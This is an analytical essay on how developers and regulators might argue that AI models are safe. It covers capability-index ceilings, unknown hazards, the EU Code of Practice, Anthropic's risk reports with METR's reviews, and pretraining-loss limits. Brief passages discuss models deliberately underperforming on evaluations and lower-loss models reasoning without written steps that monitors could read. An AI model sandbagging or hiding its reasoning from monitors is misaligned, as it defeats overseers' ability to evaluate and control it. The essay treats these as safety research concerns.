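Epoch AI has also compared the index with performance on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded the output by the standard they would apply to a human employee. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements. Their index scores were two points apart, so the index predicted this result very well. The match may be partly luck, because the test had only 11 tasks and a few results can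 move the average a good deal.

The index is a poorer guide to whether a model can do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees, including the two with the highest index scores. (Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.) In the October test, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks that call for judgment. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, so a high index score may overstate a model's ability at open-ended work. A regulator could not tell from an index score alone what a model can do.

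Other tests of the same generation of models found similar unevenness. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 domains, including biology, cybersecurity and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 general and often expert, and thinks its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. That makes it harder to guess where a model's score will be misleading.

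The problem is greatest for narrow systems. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on the index despite being very capable in their own domain. That description would fit many models built for scientific work.

### What the leftover variation allows

These correlations allow a rough estimate of risk. Suppose a model's general capability is 1 standard deviation above the average model's, and an untested hazard requires an ability 2.5 standard deviations above average in its own domain. If ρ is the correlation between general capability and ability in that domain, the model's expected ability there is ρ standard deviations above average. Its actual ability varies around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²).

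At a correlation of 0.9, the expected ability is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.44. The hazard's requirement is 1.6 above the expected ability, or 3.67 standard deviations. If abilities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the chance that the model meets the requirement is about 0.01%. At a correlation of 0.7, the expected ability is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the requirement is only 2.52 standard deviations above the expected ability, and the chance rises to about 0.6%.

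The risk grows with the number of untested domains, even if either figure might seem tolerable for one. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous in one domain, and there are 50 independent untested domains, the chance that it is dangerous in at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^50. This is about 0.6% at a correlation of 0.9 and about 25% at 0.7, so a drop of 0.2 in the correlation makes the risk some 40 times greater.

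Published results cover this whole range. The share of variance a common factor explains is roughly the square of its typical correlation with a benchmark, so each study's results imply a correlation and therefore a risk for the model in the example.

| Source | Models and tests | Share explained | Implied correlation | Chance in one domain | Chance in at least one of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
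| Krakauer, all periods | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | 0.95 | 0.00005% | 0.002% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 8 benchmarks | nearly 80% | 0.89 | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | 0.87 | 0.05% | 3% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% | 0.81 | 0.2% | 9% |
| Krakauer, latest period | 4 models, 4 benchmarks | 64% | 0.80 | 0.2% | 11% |
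| Epoch AI | models with at least 8 scores, up to 39 benchmarks | about 50% | 0.71 | 0.6% | 25% |

The most reassuring row is based on five benchmarks. The least reassuring is based on the widest selection, and its figure is probably the most relevant because a ceiling is supposed to cover every domain. None of these researchers set out to estimate the risk from untested hazards, and the last three columns are only as reliable as the assumptions behind the example.

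### Where the calculation can fail

The calculation treats the correlation as known and equal in every domain, but Epoch AI's correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96 even among benchmarks in the index. Suppose 45 of the 50 untested domains have a correlation of 0.9 and the other five have 0.46. The total risk is then nearly 6%, about ten times what it would be if all 50 had 0.9, and the five exceptions account for about 90% of it. An average correlation is therefore the wrong statistic for a safety case, because most of the risk comes from the domains that the common factor predicts worst, which may well be those least like existing benchmarks.

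Uncertainty about the correlation similarly weakens the inference. A developer who thinks that correlations of 0.9 and 0.7 are equally likely should average the corresponding risks, 0.6% and 25%. The result is about 13%, which is still half the risk at a correlation of 0.7.

Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations, because almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 across six years of models, and this year's models vary only half as much in general capability. If the variation that general capability doesn't explain stays the same, the correlation among this year's models is about 0.72. Each figure is correct only for its own group, so it would be a mistake to measure the model and the hazard in this year's standard deviations and then use the six-year correlation. That would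 give a risk of 0.6% instead of about 23%.

It is hard to check whether abilities follow a normal distribution at the extremes. If they do, at a correlation of 0.9 a model should exceed the hazard's requirement about once in 8,000 cases, but Krakauer's table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks is less than half full, with only about 230 scores. With so little data, distributions with somewhat fatter tails would look much the same. Under one common choice (a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same spread), the risk over 50 domains rises from 0.6% to 12% at a correlation of 0.9, and from 25% to 43% at 0.7. The estimate at 0.9 rises by a much larger factor because it depends on events further out in the tail.

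Using a bell curve also means treating a model's special strengths as random, although developers often choose them. At a correlation of 0.9, if training aimed at one domain raises the model's ability there by one standard deviation, its chance of meeting the hazard's requirement rises from 0.01% to about 8%. A developer knows what it trained for, so it can test those domains directly instead of relying on the common factor, but it may be less sure which related abilities the training improved.

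The assumption of independence, by contrast, makes the result look worse. If a model's special strengths tend to come together, as Epoch AI's second component suggests, the chance of at least one dangerous surprise is lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case, where all 50 domains still rise and fall together once the common factor is accounted for, they amount to a single domain and the 25% falls to 0.6%. But a surprise would then make the model dangerous in all 50 at once. The number 50 is invented, because nobody knows how many separate domains contain an unidentified hazard. Doubling it would raise the 25% to about 44%.

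### Abilities that appear abruptly

This inference assumes that ability in a domain rises steadily with general capability. Some researchers have reported "emergent" abilities, which are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly once models pass a certain scale. If a dangerous ability emerges this way, testing weaker models would not reveal it in advance. The correlations don't help either, because if every model scores zero on a benchmark, there is no variation to correlate with anything.

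Critics have replied that the suddenness often comes from how tests are scored. Suppose the answer to a problem has 20 digits and a model gets credit only if all of them are right. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time will score about 1%. At 90% per digit the score is 12%, at 95% it is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. The score can therefore seem to jump even though the underlying skill improves smoothly. Kearns notes that researchers have disagreed about whether an ability was emergent because they chose different metrics. Ruan and colleagues mention that abilities may also seem to appear suddenly because studies compared too few models to see the points in between.

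Ruan and colleagues tested this with their larger collection of models. They found that performance on several abilities that others had described as emergent followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could predict from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The critics seem to be right about those cases. But a smooth curve can still be steep. On the kind of S-shaped curve they used, if an increase in general capability takes a model from 1% to 50% success, a second increase of the same size would take it to 99%.

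The argument about scoring is also less reassuring for safety than for forecasting. An intrusion that requires 20 correct steps in a row succeeds or fails as a whole, just as the 20-digit answer does, so an all-or-nothing score is a fair measure of the danger even if it poorly reflects how the skill develops. Testers who measured success at each step could detect the danger in advance. In an untested domain nobody takes that measurement, so gradual improvement gives no more warning than a sudden jump would.

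### Matching abilities to demands

Zhou and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing a model's profile of abilities with a task's profile of demands. They rate each task on fixed scales from 0 to "5+", using written descriptions of what each level requires. For example, a well-known puzzle that asks where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A model's ability on each scale comes from the levels of demand at which it begins to fail. Unlike a common factor, it does not depend on which other models are in the study.

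They had a language model apply 18 such scales to 16,108 questions, after checking that its ratings agreed well with people's. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The last two account for a question's length and how unusual it is, which can make it harder or easier without changing the skill involved. The unusualness scale helps separate ability from memory, since a model may answer a common question correctly only because it saw the answer in training.

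The profiles also show why an overall score predicts so little about a particular task. Zhou and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. That score doesn't help predict whether the model will solve a given problem from the set, easy or hard, and it is a poor guide to performance on other mathematics tests. In their comparison of three model families, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while training to reason at length improved logic, mathematics and even the understanding of other minds. A factor that mostly reflects size would miss much of the improvement from reasoning training.

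Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on the demand ratings to predict success on unfamiliar tasks. It outperformed both a specially trained language model and predictors based on the wording of the questions. This is the most direct evidence available that testers can infer performance in one area from performance in others. However, the evidence is limited to questions with answers that a grader could check, and planning an attack against people who fight back is a very different sort of task.

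Rating a task requires a description of it, but no model has to perform it. A developer making a safety case could therefore use the ratings to estimate a model's chance of succeeding at a dangerous task without testing the model on it. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same kind of ratings to choose small sets of test questions that stand in for large ones. Smaller test sets would let a developer test a model in more domains on the same budget and infer its performance in fewer.

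A developer cannot rate a hazard that nobody has identified, because there is no description of it to rate. At most, the developer could claim that the model fails at anything requiring, say, level 4 in logical reasoning, and then argue that every route to severe harm requires at least that level. The scales would also have to include whichever ability the model lacks. None of the 16 ability and knowledge scales listed in *Scales++* covers carrying out a long plan or avoiding detection, although Prunty and colleagues' profiles do include planning.

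## Setting the height of the ceiling

A developer who claims that a model fails at anything requiring level 4 in logical reasoning still has to explain why level 4 is low enough, because a capability index doesn't show where danger begins. Developers can look for that point in the capabilities that known harms require, in what people of similar skill have managed to do, or in what has happened since companies released earlier models. All three approaches need tests for specific hazards at some stage, so a general ceiling isn't enough on its own. The first approach covers only harms that someone has already identified, while the other two also take in attempts by routes that no safety team wrote down.

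### What known harms demand

Most company frameworks start from known harms. Google DeepMind, for instance, has defined its thresholds as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model needs for the foreseeable paths to severe harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer) compares relying on such thresholds to crossing a minefield while avoiding only the mines a detector can find.

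Their best example comes from Anthropic's March 2025 policy. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that no threat it had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk, but it left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand that capability well enough. The criticism is fair, since a poor understanding of a hazard is no evidence that the hazard requires much capability.

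To turn a set of thresholds into one ceiling, a developer also has to put them on a common scale. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the point of view of an imaginary developer, shows how much the thresholds can differ. A model reaches the cyberattack threshold when it has a 50% chance of solving challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. It reaches the biological threshold when it scores about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had added safeguards as a precaution. For AI research, the threshold is completing an eight-hour project or more than doubling researchers' speed. METR left the threshold for harmful manipulation blank for developers to fill in.

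To find the lowest of these thresholds on a general index, evaluators would have to run many models through both the index and each hazard's own tests, then record the index score at which models begin to reach each threshold. Hazard-specific tests would therefore set the ceiling, even though it would be expressed as a general score. Manipulation has no threshold to convert to an index score, so even for these four known hazards, the lowest score would remain unknown.

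### The work behind one threshold

The template for cyberattack by Goemans and colleagues shows how much a developer has to establish for a single hazard. Its top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They don't put a number on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical threshold reliably.

The developer first breaks this claim down into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier up. The developer may have chosen the wrong risk models, since governments keep some methods of attack secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities, which may know of easier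 attacks that the developer doesn't.

The proxy tasks come next. In this case they are two sets of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to retrieve a hidden string from a practice system. One set tests finding flaws and the other tests exploiting them. To choose the pass marks, testers need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search, but volunteers in a study may not try as hard as real attackers. A company that wants to release its model also has an incentive to pick tasks the model fails. The combined scores may also miss abilities that are more dangerous together than apart.

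The developer then chooses the evaluation settings. Testers can watch people use the model as a chatbot, or let it work as an agent, alone or with occasional hints. Both matter, because a skilled attacker might be able to do more by building an agent than by chatting with the model. Testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little gain. Even then, outsiders may have better methods that they keep secret, and a state might train the model on a private database of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues propose setting conservative thresholds, so that a modest improvement after release does not make the model dangerous.

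The model may also underperform on purpose. They expect fine-tuning to expose this unless the model's abilities have jumped suddenly, though fine-tuning can fail if the examples show a method that doesn't suit the model.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later work attach probabilities. Doing so would make the result look weaker. If a case needed eight independent claims to be true and each had a 95% chance, the chance that all eight were true would be 66%. If a claim were false, the developer would have failed to show that the model was safe, but the model might still be safe. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge", and it remains even when every test is sound.

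### What people of similar skill can do

The cyber template bases its pass marks on human performance, and a developer could set a general ceiling the same way. Millions of people know as much chemistry as a good undergraduate and can plan a week's work. Some of them want to do terrible things, yet hardly any have killed hundreds of people through those skills alone. A model that is no better than such a person at anything probably couldn't kill that many either. This argument is appealing because it covers routes to harm that nobody has listed, since those people were free to try whatever they could think of.

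How much safety a ceiling provides depends on the number of attempts to cause harm. If an event has not happened in N trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/N. Suppose that people as capable as the ceiling allows had spent a total of 5,000 years trying to cause severe harm without success. Their chance of success would then be at most about 0.06% per year of effort. But many copies of a model can run at once. At a rate of 0.06%, a thousand copies working independently for a year would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

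Models also don't have the same mix of skills as people. A model might match an apprentice at finding software flaws and a professor at recalling the literature, and there is no group of people like that whose record we could check. When Anthropic surveyed 16 of its technical staff about Claude Opus 4.6, nearly all thought it unlikely that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, yet their median estimate was that it doubled productivity. A person who couldn't do an entry-level researcher's job would be very unlikely to double a colleague's output.

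A comparison with people should also take account of cost. In METR's example framework, one criterion for cyberattack is whether the model's attacks would cost no more than hiring human experts. If a model offered expert skill at a small fraction of an expert's salary, people who could never have paid for an attack could afford one.

### What released models have done

The record of released models avoids some of these problems, because one language model resembles another much more than it resembles a person. The European Union's rules include such a comparison. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The company makes this comparison separately for each "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose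 models. Companies must always consider four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others.

The existing model has to qualify as a safe reference model for the risk in question:

1. It was on the market before the publication of the Code's safety chapter on 10 July 2025. Alternatively, it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
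2. The company has enough information about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies, affordances and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models, and for others if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets these conditions:

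1. After going through the process of identifying risks, the company does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which the new model could cause this kind of harm.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, all of the new model's scores are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
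3. There are no known differences between the models that could reasonably be foreseen to increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

The company must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. A model that qualifies does not need independent external evaluation for that risk. METR's example framework also allows lighter testing, less monitoring after release and simpler reporting, but requires the full assessment for any risk where the new model doesn't qualify. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

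This is stricter than a ceiling on a general index because the company compares scores one benchmark at a time, so a low average can't mask a high score in a dangerous area. Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 would not be enough by itself. The Code also seems to prevent small increases from accumulating over a series of releases, because a reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. A model that skipped part of it could not become the reference for the next one.

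The provision is weaker on hazards nobody has identified. A company can rely on an older model simply because it was on the market in time, and the conditions depend on known differences and foreseeable scenarios. At best, the comparison shows that the new model adds little to a risk that already exists.

The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. But the Commission can now enforce the Act. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office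 sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Companies have made similar comparisons. Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. It uses the comparison to decide which models need closer scrutiny, not to certify any as safe, so an error in it does less damage. METR's example framework exempts a model from some security requirements if a better open-weight model is already available, since a thief could download that one instead.

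A clean record after release is easy to overvalue. In a separate review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) acknowledged that several weeks of public use without major incidents had made it more confident. By the same 3/N rule, though, six months without a severe incident excludes only rates above about six a year. Showing that the rate is below Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of one in ten million per year would take 30 million years without a severe incident. Failed attacks and near misses are more informative because they happen often enough to count.

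The record may also look better than it should because nobody has noticed a problem yet. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists on the report of the same name, reports that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The gap lasted eleven months before the company noticed it, and Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

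### One field as a stand-in for all research

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contains an argument that closely resembles a general ceiling. Anthropic was concerned that a model might automate research in fields such as energy, robotics, cyberwarfare or AI itself, and so upset the balance of power or give a misaligned model dangerous technology. It rated the risk of catastrophe as very low.

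Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was not close to fully automating research in the key fields. It used AI research, the field it understands best, as an "early proxy" for the others rather than testing the model in all of them. It applied the same conclusion to its other models because their general capabilities were weaker.

Opus 4.6 was already nearing the limits of the tests Anthropic used. It scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. On another, it scored 0.613, and only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence with an entry-level researcher. It solved about 21 of 45 hard problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test of software engineering. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher.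 The staff said it could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. METR thought AI research was probably a good early proxy, but pointed out that Anthropic had given no argument for this. It suggested comparing models with human experts in several fields. In terms of the general claim, Anthropic had estimated r(h) for one field and assumed that r(h) was no lower in any other.

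METR also questioned whether full automation was the right threshold. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction of research, progress could still accelerate enormously. METR said it was uncertain whether a model's inability to fully automate research was enough to make the risk low. Better measurement of Opus 4.6 would not have settled this, because METR's objection was to where the ceiling was set.

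The survey's lowest option was "<50% chance", so a respondent who put the probability at 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. The title and wording also hinted that the aim was to rule the capability out. Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting this person as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text, so it prepared an updated review that left out this criticism and one minor point. The objections about the proxy, the threshold and the wide answer category remained.

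METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating any risky field of science. That is reasonable evidence about a model already in use, but a developer deciding whether to release a new model has no record of public use to consult. By August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low rather than very low.

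### The chance that an unknown hazard demands less

Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the chance that they have failed to anticipate a dangerous capability. A simple symmetry argument gives a starting figure, but the figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many hazards remain unidentified.

Suppose a developer has identified n hazards, has worked out r(h) for each, and sets the ceiling just below the lowest. Suppose also that there are m hazards nobody has identified. Assume that known and unknown hazards are exchangeable, which means that whether a hazard is on the list tells us nothing about how much capability it requires. Each of the n + m hazards is then equally likely to have the lowest requirement of all, ignoring ties. The ceiling is too high whenever that hazard is one of the m unknown ones, so

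chance that the ceiling is too high = m/(n + m).

The chance is one in six with five known hazards and one unknown, and one in two with five of each. If the developer thinks zero, one and five unknown hazards are equally likely, the average is about 22%. These figures don't depend on the scale or on how the requirements are spread out.

The chance doesn't depend on the quality of the tests either. Better tests would locate the lowest known requirement more precisely, but with one unknown hazard the chance would still be one in six. A longer list of known hazards lowers the chance slowly, since reducing it to 1% would take 99 known hazards for every unknown one.

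These figures are not the chance of a catastrophe. For one to happen, a model's capability would also have to fall between the level the unknown hazard requires and the ceiling, somebody (or the model) would have to find a way to cause it, and the deployment would have to allow it.

### Whether the symmetry is fair

People tend to find easy ways of causing harm first, and criminals and armies have been looking for a long time. Goemans and colleagues tell developers to look especially for the easiest attacks. If these searches have worked, the hazards still missing from the list should be harder than average, and m/(n + m) is too pessimistic. But developers may list a hazard because it is dramatic or because they know how to test for it. Biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure take a lot of skill, while a hazard that takes very little may seem too ordinary to list. The optimistic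 view seems more plausible for conventional crimes than for harms that only became possible with AI, which people have had little time to look for.

A weight can express either view. If there are n known hazards and m unknown ones, and each unknown hazard is w times as likely as each known one to have the lowest requirement, the chance that an unknown hazard has the lowest requirement is wm/(n + wm). With five of each, that chance is 33% if w is 0.5, 50% if w is 1, and 67% if w is 2.

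Hazards are also hard to count. A list might contain one biological hazard and four variants of cyberattack that require nearly the same level of capability, in which case it has only two distinct entries. One unknown hazard of a different kind would then have a one in three chance of requiring the least capability, rather than one in six.

### Adding a margin

A developer can allow for missing hazards by setting the ceiling some way below the easiest known one. The benefit depends on how much requirements vary. If they follow a normal distribution, and we measure the margin in standard deviations of the requirements, the chance that at least one unknown hazard still falls below the ceiling is:

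| Margin | 5 known, 1 unknown | 5 known, 5 unknown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 50% |
| 1 standard deviation | 3.5% | 14% |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Margins therefore work much better than lengthening the list, at least in theory. They work less well if the distribution has a longer tail of easy hazards. For example, under a Gumbel distribution with the same standard deviation and a margin of two standard deviations, the chance that an unknown hazard falls below the ceiling is 1.5% if there is one unknown hazard and 7% if there are five.

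With only five known hazards, the developer also can't estimate the standard deviation accurately. Even if the requirements are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be almost three times the estimate, so a margin that looks like two standard deviations may be only 0.7.

A wide margin can also rule out useful models. Suppose five hazards require capability levels of 4, 5.5, 6, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The standard deviation of these levels is about 1.5, so a margin of two standard deviations below the lowest would put the ceiling at about 1, which would exclude most of the models anyone would want to use.

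### Leaving out a known hazard

A developer can partly test a rule for setting ceilings by pretending not to know about one of the hazards on its list. It applies the rule to the other hazards and checks whether the resulting ceiling would have been low enough to rule out the omitted one. It then repeats the test for each remaining hazard.

Suppose a rule sets the ceiling one point below the lowest requirement among the same five hazards. If any one of the four harder hazards is left out, the ceiling stays at 3, which is low enough to rule out all five. If the easiest is left out, the ceiling rises to 4.5 and the rule fails, because a model at 4.2 would pass despite being able to cause harm through the missing hazard. A margin of two points would put the ceiling at 3.5 in that case, and the rule would succeed.

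Without a margin, the test always fails when the developer removes the easiest hazard. Adding a margin makes the result depend only on whether the margin is larger than the gap between the two lowest requirements, so success is weak evidence. Leaving out a whole family of hazards, such as all those involving biology, is a harder test and closer to the situation where nobody has noticed an entire kind of harm.

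We could also check exchangeability using the dates when people identified each hazard. If the order of discovery were unrelated to difficulty, the tenth hazard would have a one in ten chance of being the easiest so far, the ninth a one in nine chance, and so on. Over ten hazards, we should therefore expect 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9, new minimums in difficulty, counting the first. A much higher number would suggest that people found the hard hazards first, in which case m/(n + m) is too optimistic. Ten hazards are too few to show this clearly, because chance alone would often produce two or four new minimums.

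A developer could use the same dates to test the margin more realistically, because the hazards left out would be ones people had actually missed. For example, the developer could set a ceiling using only the hazards identified by 2022, then check whether any hazard identified since then requires less capability than that ceiling.

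## Limits on training loss and computing power

Some proposed limits restrict how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, or how much computing power goes into it. They aren't based on known harms, human performance or the record of earlier models. The number stays the same whatever the hazard, so a regulator can apply such a limit without naming a hazard, which appeals to people worried about unidentified ones. But someone still has to choose the number, and neither quantity shows at what level a model becomes dangerous.

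### How training loss works

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text that developers kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every other token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

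L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens, and perplexity is e^L. If a model gave the last three words of the sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, its loss on them would be 1.07 and its perplexity 2.9. Its predictions would be about as uncertain as a choice among 2.9 equally likely words. Lower loss means better prediction, so a loss limit of 0.70 would forbid models with a loss below 0.70.

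### Pachocki's proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using this number to pace the whole industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are equivalent. A token to which a model assigned probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a better predictor produces a smaller file.

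A model that compresses text better is plausibly more capable in general. It will predict the next line of an unfamiliar program better if it can infer what the program does, and the next line of a chemistry paper better if it has learned some chemistry. Every ability that helps with prediction lowers the loss, including abilities nobody thought to test. Loss also keeps falling after models have reached the maximum scores on benchmarks, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training begin.

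However, loss is an average, so it can barely change when a model gains a rare skill. Suppose a model improves on only one token in every 100,000, and the probability it gives the right answer there rises from 1% to 90%. Its loss falls by 0.000045, which most measurements would not distinguish from noise. The change still matters a great deal if that token is the step in a laboratory procedure that amateurs always get wrong.

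OpenAI published its own figures with the essay. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the company has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019 and has used internal code as the test text for every model from GPT-3.5 onward. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems when loss reached about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that developers may not be testing for them yet.

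Nothing about the window explains why danger should begin there. At a loss of 0.69, a model gives the right token a probability of 50% (as a geometric mean), compared with 47% at a loss of 0.76 and 37% for GPT-3.5. Pachocki chose the window by extrapolating from recent progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). This is the main gap in the proposal, because researchers can forecast the loss fairly well but match losses to abilities only after a model is trained.

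Models may reach the window soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At the recent rate, loss would fall from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the older rate, it would take about one and a half years to reach 0.70 and two and a half to reach 0.68. These estimates are rough because the recent rate is based on less than a year of models and OpenAI accepts that its test set is small.

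Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. He doesn't propose the window itself as the limit, and Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that he gives neither a level nor a date for the first limit. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the window, and to have red teams attack the safety cases for those models by the time anyone first uses them.

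He ties the limit to monitoring because OpenAI has evidence that lower loss makes monitoring harder. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing anything down. If a model can plan an attack this way, a monitor has no written steps to read. The study used the ability to reason without writing as one of two imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor. The other was how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, which can increase with reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards successful outputs.

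This makes the proposal more of a control argument than an inability argument. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyberattack, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761. A limit anywhere near 0.70 would therefore permit models that are known to be capable of severe harm. Such a limit couldn't show that a permitted model is too weak to be dangerous, but it could still be sensible if developers can supervise models above that loss and not those below it.

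On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, put the idea more broadly, proposing that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They also wrote that in September OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models, "at a real competitive cost". In an interview published in December, Pachocki said, "We must establish a stopping point". Altman and Brockman's essay sets no fixed level and, as The Rupture Brief notes, names no outside verifier or government overseer, so the agreement it proposes would depend on each company's willingness to stop.

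### The model that a cap would stop first

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The fullest report of the figures is 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the exchange:

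| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit that barred models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Any limit high enough to stop o3, which means above 0.902, would also have stopped GPT-4.5.

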